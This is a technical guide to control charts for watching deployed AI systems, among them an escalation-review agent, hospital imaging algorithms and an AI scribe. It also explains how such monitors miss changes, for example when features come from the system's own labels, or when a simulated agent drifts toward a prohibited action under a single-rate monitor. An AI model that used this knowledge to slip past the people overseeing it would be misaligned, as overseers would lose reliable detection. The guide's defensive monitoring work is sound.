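A baseline needs at least a year of data to include yearly patterns such as holidays and tax deadlines, and one year shows each of them only once. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, chose its reference data. The team monitors 17 image-analysis algorithms that it built, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. For counts, such as how often radiologists use an algorithm's results, it sets limits from data before the current calendar year, to allow for changes in the total number of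 scans. For features of the images and patients, it uses the data from the algorithm's development, and may widen the accepted range once the algorithm has performed adequately on new values.

The team's weekly monitoring found problems with the algorithms' inputs, infrastructure and use more often than errors in their output. Two algorithms stopped running, one because the description of a type of scan had changed and the other because of a change in technical architecture. Interactions with a third jumped because a new user was selecting its results by mistake. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed increasingly often during 2024, mainly on large images with thin slices from a new kind of scanner. Its monthly failure rate kept rising, but the running average stayed below 5%, and the team did not work out the cause until its annual review. With a running average,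 a slow rise becomes part of the baseline used for comparison, which is also a risk of the rolling baseline updates that AWS recommends.

### Why high volume makes the limits too narrow

The binomial formula assumes that every case is an independent draw with the same chance of escalation each day. In practice, that chance varies slightly from day to day for many harmless reasons. This variation makes little difference at low volume but can make the chart useless at high volume.

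Suppose a larger operator runs the same system on 50,000 cases a day and the system again escalates 8%. The distance from the centre line to each limit is

3√(0.08 × 0.92/50,000) = 0.0036,

or 0.36 percentage points, so the limits are 7.64% and 8.36%. Now let the underlying rate vary harmlessly between days with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. At 1,000 cases a day, where the limits are 2.6 percentage points from the centre, about 0.5% of days would raise a false alarm. At 50,000 cases, 26% would.

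This is overdispersion, meaning more variation between periods than the simple formula predicts. Mohammed, Panesar and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical process control charts for attribute data involving very large sample sizes*, trace the problem to charts that account for variation within periods but not between them. They warn that overdispersion can lead hospitals to take the wrong actions. *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* gives an example from a circuit-board factory that inspected between 200,000 and 400,000 strips a day. The daily defect rate was outside the limits on 23 of 25 days, and a thorough investigation found no special cause.

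AI systems have an extra source of overdispersion because one model repeats the same error across many similar cases. Suppose a payroll company changes the reference text on its transfers, and 400 nearly identical payments reach the system in one day. Forty analysts would disagree about some of them, and their mistakes would partly cancel out. A single model may well escalate them all, which would add about 0.7 percentage points to the day's rate, twice the distance to the control limit.

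If decisions on any two cases from the same day have correlation ρ, the variance of the daily rate over n cases is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the binomial value. The harmless variation of 0.3 percentage points corresponds to a ρ of only 0.00012. That increases the variance by 12% at 1,000 cases a day and multiplies it by seven at 50,000.

### Laney's correction, step by step

In 2002, David Laney published a correction that estimates the extra variation from the data. His p′ ("p-prime") chart is named after the p-chart, the standard chart for a proportion. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a chapter of an online guide to control charts, supplies data for a worked example. For each of 20 weeks, the data give the number of patients seen within four hours at major emergency departments in the English health service, out of about 280,000 a week.

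1. Divide the total seen in time by the total number of patients to get the centre line, p̄ = 95.29%.
2. Calculate each week's binomial standard error, σᵢ = √(p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ). It is about 0.04 percentage points every week.
3. Express each week's distance from the centre in standard errors, zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄)/σᵢ. Week 1, at 95.03%, gives −6.5, and week 2, at 95.45%, gives +4.0.
4. Take the absolute difference between each week's z and the next. The first is 10.5, and the average of all 19 is 12.0.
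5. Divide this average by 1.128, the average difference between two independent standard normal values. The result is σz = 10.6.
6. Set the limits at p̄ ± 3σᵢσz.

The uncorrected limits are about 95.2% and 95.4%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. The corrected limits are about 94.0% and 96.6%, and every week falls inside them. For the system with 50,000 cases a day, σz would be about 2.7, which widens the limits from 7.64% and 8.36% to about 7.0% and 9.0%.

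If the data really are binomial, σz is close to 1 and the correction changes little. A quick test for overdispersion, described in the chapter, is to plot the same data on an individuals chart, which takes its limits from the differences between successive points. If those limits are much wider than the binomial ones, the binomial formula does not fit the data. The corrected chart can still detect real changes. Another manufacturer in the 2023 study had many unexplained points outside the binomial limits but none outside Laney's. When a later batch crossed the corrected limit, engineers traced it to variation in incoming material.

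The correction has a weakness when volume varies a lot, because it multiplies the whole binomial standard error by one factor. The variation between days does not shrink on busy days. If τ is its standard deviation, the limits should be

p̄ ± 3√(τ² + p̄(1 − p̄)/nᵢ).

Suppose the larger operator estimated σz at 50,000 cases a day and then had a day with 10,000. Laney's limits would be 2.2 percentage points from the centre instead of the correct 1.2. On a day with 100,000 cases, they would be 0.7 points away instead of 0.9. *Monitoring proportions with two components of common cause variation* (Goedhart and Woodall, 2021) proposes a method for data in which both the underlying rate and the volume vary.

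Correlation between successive days causes a different error. A week-long fraud campaign, for example, makes neighbouring days resemble each other, so the differences in step 4 are small and σz comes out too low. Minitab, a maker of statistical software, notes in its documentation that such correlation can make data appear to vary less than the binomial formula predicts. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days, σz is about 30% too small, so about one day in 29 falls outside the limits by chance. With 60 baseline days, a correlation above about 0.26 is unlikely to arise by chance.

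The usual remedy, according to Zwetsloot and colleagues, is to fit a time-series model that predicts each day from earlier ones and to chart the prediction errors. This makes lasting behavioural drift harder to detect, because the model starts to predict the new level after a shift. With a correlation of 0.5, only half of the shift remains in the errors from the second day on. A simpler option is to estimate σz as the ordinary standard deviation of the z values, which correlation distorts much less if the baseline is long enough.

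Any correction estimated from the baseline includes the effects of whatever caused the extra variation. If the system regularly misjudged batches of similar cases, later errors of the same kind could fall within the wider limits and go undetected. The operator should therefore examine the batches during the audit, and can count a group of nearly identical cases as one case before calculating the rate.

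### Adjusting for case mix

Some of the variation between days comes from case mix, and the operator can remove it by calculating how many escalations the baseline system would have made on each day's cases. Gandy and Kvaløy recommend regression models wherever the monitored units differ, and mention hospital patients and bank customers. For a yes-or-no decision the usual choice is logistic regression. Using the baseline cases, the operator fits

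log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) = b₀ + b₁xᵢ₁ + b₂xᵢ₂ + …,

where pᵢ is the probability that the system escalates case i, and the x's are features of the case such as the rule that fired, the amount of money and the type of customer. Each day, the expected number of escalations E is the sum of the pᵢ over that day's cases. If the system actually escalated O cases, the operator plots

z = (O − E)/√Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

with limits at ±3, multiplied by σz if overdispersion remains.

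If the share of complex cases in the example doubles to 20%, an unchanged system escalates 110 cases a day instead of 80. E also rises to 110, so z stays near zero. If the share doubles and the system also starts escalating only 20% of complex cases instead of 35%, it escalates 40 routine and 40 complex cases, and the overall rate stays at 8%. The adjusted chart compares these 80 escalations with an expected 110 and gives z = −3.3, which raises an alarm.

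The same probabilities can feed a risk-adjusted cumulative sum, which updates after every case. In either chart, E is the number of cases the baseline system would have escalated, rightly or wrongly, so it does not measure how many should have been escalated. The operator should also keep the unadjusted chart, because reviewers have to handle the extra 30 cases whatever caused them.

Fitting a model adds estimation error. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise using one part of the baseline to fit the model and the other to set the limits. This is practical with a year of data but wasteful with two months. Gandy and Kvaløy's bootstrap avoids the split by resampling cases together with their features and refitting the model each time. A model also gives little information about kinds of case that were not in the baseline. Cook and colleagues describe monitoring that notifies staff when a new category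 appears, such as a new scanner model, and a similar check would alert an operator when E has become unreliable.

The features must not come from the system under observation. Suppose the system labels each case as routine or complex, and the operator uses that label in the model. After an update, the system labels half of the complex cases as routine. It now labels 50 of each day's 1,000 cases as complex and escalates 35% of those and 5% of the other 950, for a total of 65. Because the model uses the same labels, its expected count, E, is also 65, so z is zero even though 15 fewer cases a day reach a person. If the labels had been assigned before the cases reached the system, E would have stayed at 80.

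The same problem affects the system's risk scores, its written summaries and the number of evidence checks it made. It can also arise indirectly, through features such as the number of times a customer's earlier cases were escalated. That number falls as the system escalates less, which gradually lowers the expected rate too. The safest features are fixed before the system sees the case and come from sources that its past decisions do not affect.

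## Choosing and calculating the chart

Charts differ in how they compare new data with the baseline. Some use only the current day's data, some add up evidence over many days, and some combine several measures into one. The right chart depends on the kind of measure and the size of the change the operator wants to detect.

| What the operator wants to watch | Suitable chart |
|---|---|
| Escalation rate, undecided rate or share of shallow closures | p-chart |
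| Investigation depth | Individuals chart of the mean logarithm of depth |
| Escalations that happen only a few times a day | Chart of the number of cases between escalations |
| A small, lasting change in any measure | Exponentially weighted moving average or cumulative sum |
| A rate while the case mix varies | Risk-adjusted cumulative sum |
| Several measures together | Hotelling's T-squared or chi-squared chart |

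### Rates

For a day on which X of n cases escalate, the p-chart plots X/n and compares it with

p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n),

where p̄ is the baseline rate. In the example system, the standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92/1,000) = 0.0086, so the limits are 2.6 percentage points either side of 8%, or about 5.4% and 10.6%. The same formula works for the undecided rate. It also works for the share of shallow closures, with the day's closures as n.

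An unchanged system would exceed the upper limit on about 0.21% of days and drop below the lower limit on about 0.09%, because a binomial count with a low rate has a longer tail above its average than below it. The chart is therefore a little slow to signal a fall in escalations, which is usually the more dangerous direction. *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, a page from a software manual, describes an alternative called probability limits, where the user picks the chance of crossing and the software calculates the limits. In the example, this would move each limit by only about one case, but it matters more for rarer events.

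### Depth

Once the operator has checked the raw baseline for outliers, the mean logarithm of depth is better to chart than the mean depth, because very long investigations distort it less. If one case sends the example system into a loop of 400 checks, that case alone raises the day's mean depth by about 3%, but the mean logarithm by the equivalent of only 0.4%.

The logarithm also gives more weight to shallow cases. In the example, the update left the mean at 12 checks, with 4 on a fifth of cases and 14 on the rest. It would have lowered the mean natural logarithm from 2.485 to 2.389, equivalent to a fall from 12 checks to 10.9. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the operator should either add one to every count or chart cases with no checks separately.

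Limits based on the scatter between cases within a day would be too narrow at this volume, for the same reason that binomial limits are. An individuals chart avoids the problem by using the differences between successive days:

x̄ ± 2.66 × (average absolute difference between one day and the next).

The factor 2.66 is 3 divided by 1.128, which also appears in Laney's correction. If the daily mean logarithm typically changes by 0.02 from one day to the next, the limits are 2.485 ± 0.053, or about 11.4 and 12.7 checks, and they would have triggered an alarm on the first day of the update.

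A p-chart of shallow closures is easier to explain to reviewers, and an alarm on it gives them a list of cases to read. However, it cannot detect a general decline that stays above the minimum. If every investigation shrank from 12 checks to 10, no case would fall below the minimum of 8, but the mean logarithm would drop by 0.18, so both charts are worth keeping.

### Rare escalations

Suppose a different system escalates only 0.2% of its 1,000 daily cases. About 13% of days would have no escalations even if nothing had changed, so a daily chart could never signal a fall. The operator can instead count the cases between one escalation and the next. If each case has the same chance p of escalation, the probability that a gap exceeds g cases is

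(1 − p)^g.

The average gap between escalations here is 500 cases. Setting the probability that a gap exceeds the limit to 0.00135, the share of a normal distribution more than three standard deviations above the mean, gives a limit of about 3,300 cases. An unchanged system would produce a gap that long about once a year. If the system stopped escalating altogether, the alarm would come after just over three days.

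The usual three-standard-deviation limit would be a mistake because the gaps are so skewed. Their standard deviation is about as large as their average, so the limit would be 2,000 cases and would cause a false alarm about every 27 days.

If the escalation rate only halved, to 0.1%, the gap chart would take about 26 days on average to raise an alarm. The chart is also nearly useless for detecting an increase, because two escalations in a row happen by chance once in every 500 escalations. Plotting the number of cases it takes to reach ten escalations helps with both problems, as does a cumulative sum.

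### Charts with a memory

The p-chart, the individuals chart and the gap chart signal based only on the latest point. If the escalation rate falls from 8% to 7%, the daily rate will fall below the p-chart's lower limit on only about one day in 40, although a run of low days would be obvious on the chart. Two other charts combine evidence from successive points.

The exponentially weighted moving average is

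z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1},

where x_t is today's value, z_{t−1} is yesterday's average, and the first average starts from the baseline centre line. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.2, today counts for 20% of the average, yesterday for 16%, the day before for 12.8%, and so on. The limits are

centre ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^{2t}]),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single point and L sets the width. The term in square brackets starts small and approaches 1, so the limits widen over the first few days and then settle. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an open textbook on quality control, uses λ = 0.2 with L = 2.938. It explains that a larger λ makes the chart behave more like a Shewhart chart, while a smaller one makes it behave more like a cumulative sum.

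A cumulative sum adds up the shortfalls below a reference value. For a fall in a rate,

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + nr − X_t),

where X_t is the day's number of escalations, n is the number of cases, and r is the break-even rate. A day below the break-even rate adds to the sum and a day above it reduces the sum. The sum never drops below zero, so a long good period cannot build up credit that hides a later fall. An alarm sounds when C_t exceeds a threshold h. To detect a rise, the operator keeps another sum of X_t − nr, with a break-even rate above the baseline.

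The break-even rate depends on the change that the operator wants to detect. For a fall from p₀ to p₁ it is

r = ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] ÷ ln[p₀(1 − p₁)/(p₁(1 − p₀))].

This is the rate at which the day's data fit p₀ and p₁ equally well, and it lies close to halfway between them. For a fall from 8% to 7%, it is 7.49%, or 74.9 escalations per 1,000 cases.

The table shows both charts over twelve days of invented data. The example system escalates an average of 8% of cases during the first four days and 7% during the last eight. All values are per 1,000 cases. The threshold is 35 for the cumulative sum tuned to 7% and 17 for the one tuned to 6%. Each threshold gives roughly one false alarm every two years.

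| Day | Escalations | Moving average | Its lower limit | Cumulative sum tuned to 7% | Cumulative sum tuned to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 77 | 80.0 | 73.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 73 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 86 | 80.1 | 72.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 74 | 78.9 | 72.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 6 | 61 | 75.3 | 71.9 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 78 | 75.8 | 71.8 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 72 | 75.1 | 71.7 | 14.6 | 0 |
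| 9 | 63 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 26.5 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 75 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 58 | **70.1** | 71.6 | **43.3** | 12.8 |
| 12 | 79 | 71.9 | 71.6 | **39.2** | 3.4 |

The p-chart raises no alarm, because every count is between 54 and 106. The moving average crosses its limit on day 11, the seventh day after the change, and the cumulative sum tuned to 7% crosses its threshold the same day. Some operators add an alarm for eight points in a row on the same side of the centre line. This would have caught the change on day 12, but according to the textbook chapter, such rules sharply increase false alarms.

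A cumulative sum also gives estimates of when the change happened and how large it was. The sum was last zero on day 4, so the change probably began on day 5. Dividing the sum by the seven days since then gives 43.3/7 = 6.2, and subtracting this from 74.9 gives an estimated new level of 68.7 escalations, or about 6.9%.

### Choosing the size of change in advance

The last column of the table shows what happens when the operator tunes the chart to the wrong change. A chart tuned to a fall from 8% to 6% has a break-even rate of 6.96%, so when the true rate is 7%, the sum loses an average of 0.4 a day and hardly accumulates. A chance run of low days can still push it over the threshold, but this would take about twelve days on average, compared with about eight for the chart tuned to 7%. The gap widens for smaller changes. If the rate fell only to 7.5%, the average wait would be about 70 days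 for the chart tuned to 6% and 30 days for the chart tuned to 7%.

The operator should therefore decide which change would matter before looking at any monitoring data. In the example, a fall to 7% means ten cases a day no longer reach a person. If some of those could be serious frauds, the operator should tune the chart to detect a fall to 7%. According to the textbook chapter, a cumulative sum chart is slower than a Shewhart chart to catch very large changes, so many practitioners run both.

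At higher volumes or with overdispersion, the chart should use the day's standardised distance from the centre, corrected as in Laney's chart, instead of the count X_t. The reference value is then half the change to be detected, measured in standard deviations. For the larger operator with 50,000 cases a day, the corrected standard deviation is about 0.33 percentage points, so a fall to 7% would be three standard deviations and an ordinary p-chart would detect it within days. A cumulative sum would be useful for smaller falls of around 0.3 points.

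The cumulative sum may appear in machine learning libraries as the "Page-Hinkley test". Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, note that the two are mathematically equivalent but users choose the centre differently. Quality control practitioners take it from a fixed baseline, while the machine learning literature most often uses the average of all observations so far, including those after the change. A slow decline would pull that average down, so an operator should check that the software accepts a fixed centre.

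There is some evidence that accumulation also helps with language model output. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared ways to detect when a generated text starts to contain false statements, with all detectors set to the same average run length. Adding up a detector's scores instead of judging each one separately shortened the detection delay by 4.5 tokens, while replacing a simple score with a better one shortened it by 12.9 tokens. The choice of measure mattered more than the choice of chart, and the same is probably true for investigation depth.

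### The risk-adjusted cumulative sum

The risk-adjusted cumulative sum compares every decision with the escalation probability that the baseline regression gives for that case. The operator chooses an odds multiplier R to represent the change of interest, such as 0.5 for halved odds. Each case then adds

W = y ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp)

to the sum, where p is the expected probability and y is 1 if the system escalated the case and 0 if it closed it. As before, the sum cannot fall below zero.

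In the example, p is 0.35 for complex cases and 0.05 for routine ones. With R = 0.5, closing a complex case adds 0.19 to the sum, while closing a routine case adds only 0.025. Escalating a complex case subtracts 0.50, and escalating a routine case subtracts 0.67. Closing a case that the baseline system would often have escalated is therefore much stronger evidence of a change than closing a routine one.

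Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, applied this method to two commercial AI products that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. They ran the products on stored images inside two NHS trusts (public hospital groups in Britain), so the study simulated monitoring without affecting any patients. The products reported findings on each image, and the researchers monitored how often each finding was positive. A positive finding takes the place of an escalation in the formula. They worked through four steps for each finding:

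1. They fitted a logistic regression to baseline images to predict the probability of a positive output from the patient's age and sex.
2. They set up one chart for a doubling of the odds of a positive output, which they called over-finding, and another for a halving, which they called under-finding.
3. They simulated 5,000 histories in which the product behaved exactly as the regression predicted, and set the threshold so that the chance of a false alarm was about 5%. They needed simulation because no formula gives the threshold when every patient has a different expected probability.
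4. They calculated the sums for the real outputs and recorded any crossing.

Most findings stayed stable. One product over-detected a type of lung opacity and under-detected two features of the aorta. The other over-detected masses in the centre of the chest.

These four signals are weak evidence of real drift. Each product had many findings and each finding had two charts, but the researchers did not adjust for the number of charts. A product with 20 findings would have 40 charts, which would produce two false signals on average if each had a 5% chance of one. Neither vendor updated its product during the study, so a real change would probably have come from the patients or the images, and adjusting for age and sex alone would leave much of that change in the chart. The results cover only one trust, with 898 images, because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days and the researchers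 did not extract the other trust's data in time. The study shows that hospitals can run the charts on a vendor's product without access to its internals or to confirmed diagnoses, but not how reliably the charts detect a change, because nobody introduced one.

The choice of R has the same drawback as the choice of p₁. A single chart for all cases can also miss a change that affects only one kind of case. Suppose the example system starts to escalate only 20% of complex cases, which roughly halves their odds of escalation, and treats routine cases as before. The complex cases now add about 5.4 a day to the sum, but the routine cases subtract 8.4, so the chart stays near zero. A separate chart for complex cases, with a threshold of 7.5 to allow about one false alarm a year, would signal the change in roughly a day and a half. An operator who cares about a particular kind of case needs a separate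 risk-adjusted chart for it.

When the case mix varies, a fixed threshold also makes false alarms more likely on some days than on others. Franck and colleagues solve this by recalculating the threshold at every time point. They simulate 5,000 sets of outcomes from that moment's expected probabilities, add each to a simulated past that has not yet raised an alarm, and set the threshold so that only the chosen share of the simulated sums exceeds it. In their simulations designed to average 200 time points between false alarms, the actual averages were between 205 and 234. When the odds of an event doubled, the chart took an average of 37 time points to signal with one observation per point, and about 20 with three.

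Franck and colleagues designed their chart to compare a model's forecasts with true outcomes. To monitor behaviour, an operator can use the expected escalation probabilities as the forecasts and the system's decisions as the outcomes. Their chart also has a parameter for the spread of the probabilities, which the standard risk-adjusted chart lacks. This parameter would help detect when the system began to treat different kinds of case more alike. For example, the system might escalate 26% of complex cases instead of 35%, and 6% of routine ones instead of 5%. The total would still be the expected 80 a day, so a chart of observed against expected escalations would miss the change.

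### Several measures together

Separate charts for each measure can miss an unusual combination of values. The example system escalates more and investigates more deeply on days with harder cases, so the two measures tend to rise and fall together. A day with many escalations and shallow investigations would be unusual even if each measure stayed within its own limits, and could mean that the system was passing cases on without examining them properly.

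Hotelling's T-squared turns several measures into one number:

T² = (x − x̄)ᵀS⁻¹(x − x̄).

Here x is the list of today's measures, x̄ is the list of baseline averages, and S is the baseline covariance matrix, which records how much each measure varies and how they move together. For two measures, let a and b be their distances from the centre in standard deviations and let ρ be their correlation. The formula becomes

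T² = (a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²).

If escalation and depth have a correlation of 0.7, T² is 3.8 on a day when both are 1.8 standard deviations above their means, and 21.6 on a day when escalation is 1.8 above and depth is 1.8 below. For a false-alarm rate of 0.27%, the limit is 11.8 with a very long baseline and 13.6 with a 60-day baseline, so only the second day raises an alarm.

Luis and colleagues calculated T² for the X-ray images themselves. They used a vision model to convert each image to a list of numbers, then reduced each list to 27 components. The chart flagged 78 of the 898 images, and most of the flagged images had real quality problems such as poor positioning of the patient. But the researchers set the limit near the 90th percentile of T² for these same images, so the chart was bound to flag almost a tenth of them however good they were. This method finds unusual images but does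 not test whether the stream of images has changed over time.

A chi-squared chart does the same for shares of several outcomes. It plots Σ(O − E)²/E, where O is the number of cases with each outcome and E is the number expected from the baseline. The version of the example system that can keep cases under watch usually escalates 80 cases a day, watches 60 and closes 860. Suppose that one day it watches 22 of the cases it would have escalated, so the counts become 58, 82 and 860. Both changed counts are inside their own three-standard-error limits, but the chi-squared value is 22²/80 + 22²/60 = 14.1, above the limit of 11.8.

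A simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, compared a joint measure of this type with a single rate. The authors work at the AI laboratory of Santander, a Spanish bank. Their simulated agents chose among eight types of action, one of which was prohibited, and the monitors saw 400 decisions at each step. One monitor tracked only the rate of prohibited actions. The other compared the whole distribution of actions with the expected one:

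M = 1 − D/ln 2,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions. M is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. On the day with 58, 82 and 860 cases, M would be 0.9975, just below the equivalent limit of 0.9979.

In the simulated drift, the agents only redistributed their choices among the permitted actions for 70 steps, then began to choose the prohibited one more often. With false positives held to at most 5% for both monitors, the whole-distribution monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before the prohibited rate reached 10%, while the single-rate monitor gave 12. The authors say that they constructed this drift for the purpose and that the result does not show a general advantage. Most of the difference comes from the first 70 steps, when only the whole-distribution monitor had a change to detect.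 If the agents had moved straight to the prohibited action, the single-rate monitor might well have been faster.

The more measures a joint chart includes, the larger a change in one of them has to be to raise an alarm, because the chi-squared limit rises from 11.8 with three measures to about 22 with eight. The alarm also doesn't show which measure moved or in which direction. For closure rate, escalation rate and depth, it makes sense to run one joint chart beside the separate ones and use the separate ones to interpret its alarms. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend formal corrections for the extra false alarms from running many charts. Some of these corrections use e-values, which are also the basis of a newer type of chart.

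### Charts based on betting

The thresholds for the moving average and the cumulative sum depend on assumptions about the baseline distribution, or on simulations from it. Over the past few years, statisticians have developed charts whose false-alarm guarantees require weaker assumptions. These charts are based on a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair or worse while that claim is true. The gambler cannot expect to gain if nothing has changed, so a large gain is evidence of a change. The gambler's wealth at a given moment is called an e-value.

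For a fall from 8% to 7%, each closure multiplies the wealth by 0.93/0.92, or about 1.011, and each escalation multiplies it by 0.07/0.08 = 0.875. While the system still escalates 8% of cases, the average factor is

0.92 × (0.93/0.92) + 0.08 × (0.07/0.08) = 1,

so the bet is exactly fair. If the escalation rate falls to 7%, the wealth tends to double about once a day at 1,000 cases a day.

Nobody knows in advance when a change will come, so a new gambler starts with one unit every day. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, add up the wealth of all the gamblers:

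M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (today's factor).

The chart raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. While nothing has changed, each day adds one unit of stake and no expected profit, so the expected value of M at the alarm is at most the expected number of days until the alarm. M is at least 1/α at that point, so the average run length, which is the expected number of days until a false alarm, is also at least 1/α. A threshold of 1,000 therefore guarantees an average of at least 1,000 days between false alarms, and setting it requires no simulation or table of constants.

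On the twelve invented days, M is 0.7 after day 4, 22 after day 6 and about 137 after day 10. It jumps to about 1,590 on day 11, the same day the moving average and the cumulative sum raised their alarms. The guarantee is conservative because the total usually overshoots the threshold. In this example, the true average time between false alarms would be closer to 2,000 days.

Betting also reduces the need to choose one size of change in advance. Shin and colleagues show that the average of several such totals has the same guarantee. An operator could run four totals, tuned to falls to 7.5%, 7%, 6% and 4%, and set one threshold for their average. In the worst case, the total that detects the change has to grow four times as large as it would alone. For a fall to 7%, that delays the alarm by about two days.

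The method requires fair bets, but not independent cases or a known distribution. In the example, while the system is unchanged, each new case must have at least an 8% chance of escalation, given everything seen so far. Overdispersion breaks this condition. If the system closes the first few of a batch of nearly identical payments, it will probably close the rest as well, and the gambler profits although nothing has changed. Besides counting such a batch as one case, the operator can bet against a slightly lower rate, such as 7.8%, which tolerates small harmless dips but slows detection.

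Methods that assume less about the data pay more in delay. The published comparisons all come from theory or simulation:

- *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) tested a betting chart with a threshold of 1,000 on a shift of one standard deviation. It took 17.3 points on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 13.8. An older method that also assumes little about the data took 28.5.
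- *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) monitored the misses of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. When the miss rate rose 15 percentage points above the permitted level, the median delay was 687 queries. At 4 points it was 3,047, and at 2 points the monitor detected only 31% of changes before the simulation ended. For a system with 1,000 cases a day, 3,047 cases would be about three days.
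- *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) studied charts that need no model of the baseline and only compare each new value's rank with earlier ones. It gives an example in which the delay grows with the square root of the intended average run length, whereas the usual benchmark grows with its logarithm. Raising the target from 100 to 10,000 would multiply the square root by ten but only double the logarithm. The paper proposes a procedure that restores logarithmic growth.

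Charts that compare new values with earlier ones can also miss a change if they don't detect it soon enough. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes this problem in a betting monitor that keeps learning from the data it receives. After a change, the monitor gradually absorbs the new values into its baseline, so the signal fades. Distribution-free charts of this kind also usually assume exchangeability, meaning that the order of the baseline cases carries no information. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* argues that this assumption is hard to justify for deployed systems, because users adapt to earlier responses and tools create feedback loops.

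Betting is most useful where the operator cannot say in advance what to measure. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to text and images. At each step, the monitor uses past data to estimate how the stream may have changed, bets on that estimate, and settles the bet by comparing the next observation with a set of baseline examples. Because the estimate never uses the observation that settles the bet, the monitor can keep revising its estimates without inflating false alarms. This guarantee assumes independent observations and strictly holds only as the baseline set becomes very large, but in the paper's experiments 30 baseline examples were enough to keep false alarms at the intended level.

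The method was also tested on real notes from an AI scribe, a program that drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. The streams contained drafts and doctors' edits from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the update substantially faster than those with a fixed measure. One version used a language model to express its guesses as yes-or-no questions, and the answers showed that doctors needed to remove unnecessary content less often after the update. That version was slower than those using numerical representations of the text, but the hospital's AI team found it more useful because it described the change. An operator could apply the same method to a system's written reasons for closing cases, which charts of rates or depth don't cover.

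## Setting the limits: false alarms against delay

Every chart needs a setting for how much evidence triggers an alarm. On a p-chart, this is the distance from the centre line to the limits, and on a cumulative sum chart, it is the threshold h. If the operator requires more evidence, false alarms become rarer, but a real change continues for longer before anyone investigates. The operator can calculate both effects in advance and weigh them against each other.

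### Calculating the average run length

Suppose each point independently has probability p of raising an alarm, and let A be the average number of points up to the first alarm. The operator always plots at least one point. With probability 1 − p it raises no alarm, and the wait starts again from the beginning. Therefore

A = 1 + (1 − p)A,

which gives A = 1/p. While nothing has changed, p is the daily chance of a false alarm and A is the average time between false alarms. After a change, p is the daily chance of detecting it and A is the average delay.

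In the example system, the daily number of escalations has a standard deviation of 8.58, so the usual three-sigma limits (three standard deviations from the mean) are 54.3 and 105.7. As before, p is 0.0027 and A is 370 days.

If the escalation rate falls to 7%, the mean drops to 70 and the standard deviation to 8.07. The lower limit is now 1.95 standard deviations below the mean, and the count falls below it on 2.55% of days, so the average delay before an alarm is 1/0.0255 = 39 days. Ten fewer cases reach a person each day, which adds up to about 390 missed escalations before the alarm.

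Two-sigma limits, at 62.8 and 97.2, reduce the delay to about five days but raise a false alarm every 22 days. A cumulative sum does much better than either. Its run length has no simple formula because each value depends on the one before, but an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund is accurate enough for planning. If the sum's daily step has mean m and standard deviation s, let a = m/s and b = h/s + 1.17. Then

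A ≈ (e^(−2ab) + 2ab − 1)/(2a²).

The cumulative sum tuned to a fall to 7% has a break-even rate of 74.9 escalations a day and a threshold of 35. Before a change, m = 74.9 − 80 = −5.1 and A is about 710 days. After a fall to 7%, m = 4.9 and A is just under eight days. This sum and a matching one for rises together raise about one false alarm a year, as the three-sigma chart does.

| | Three-sigma limits | Two-sigma limits | Pair of cumulative sums |
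|---|---|---|---|
| Average days between false alarms | 370 | 22 | about 360 |
| Average days to detect a fall to 7% | 39 | 5 | 8 |
| Escalations lost by then | 390 | 53 | 77 |
| Average days to detect a fall to 6% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Escalations lost by then | 90 | 31 | 60 |

Bourazas (2026), in the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, notes that a cumulative sum tuned to a given shift detects it faster than any other chart with the same false-alarm rate. The advantage is greatest for small shifts. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average delay of 38 points for a common cumulative sum to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, compared with 155 for a three-sigma chart of single values. For a shift of three standard deviations, the three-sigma chart is slightly faster, with an average delay of 2.0 points compared with 2.6. Both charts are slow to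 detect very small shifts. For a quarter of a standard deviation, JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives delays of 139 points for the cumulative sum and 281 for the three-sigma chart.

Where no approximation applies, the operator can find the threshold by trial and error. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) describes a search that runs the chart on data without a change, raises the threshold if false alarms are too frequent or lowers it if they are too rare, and repeats until the average run length reaches its target.

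### What the average leaves out

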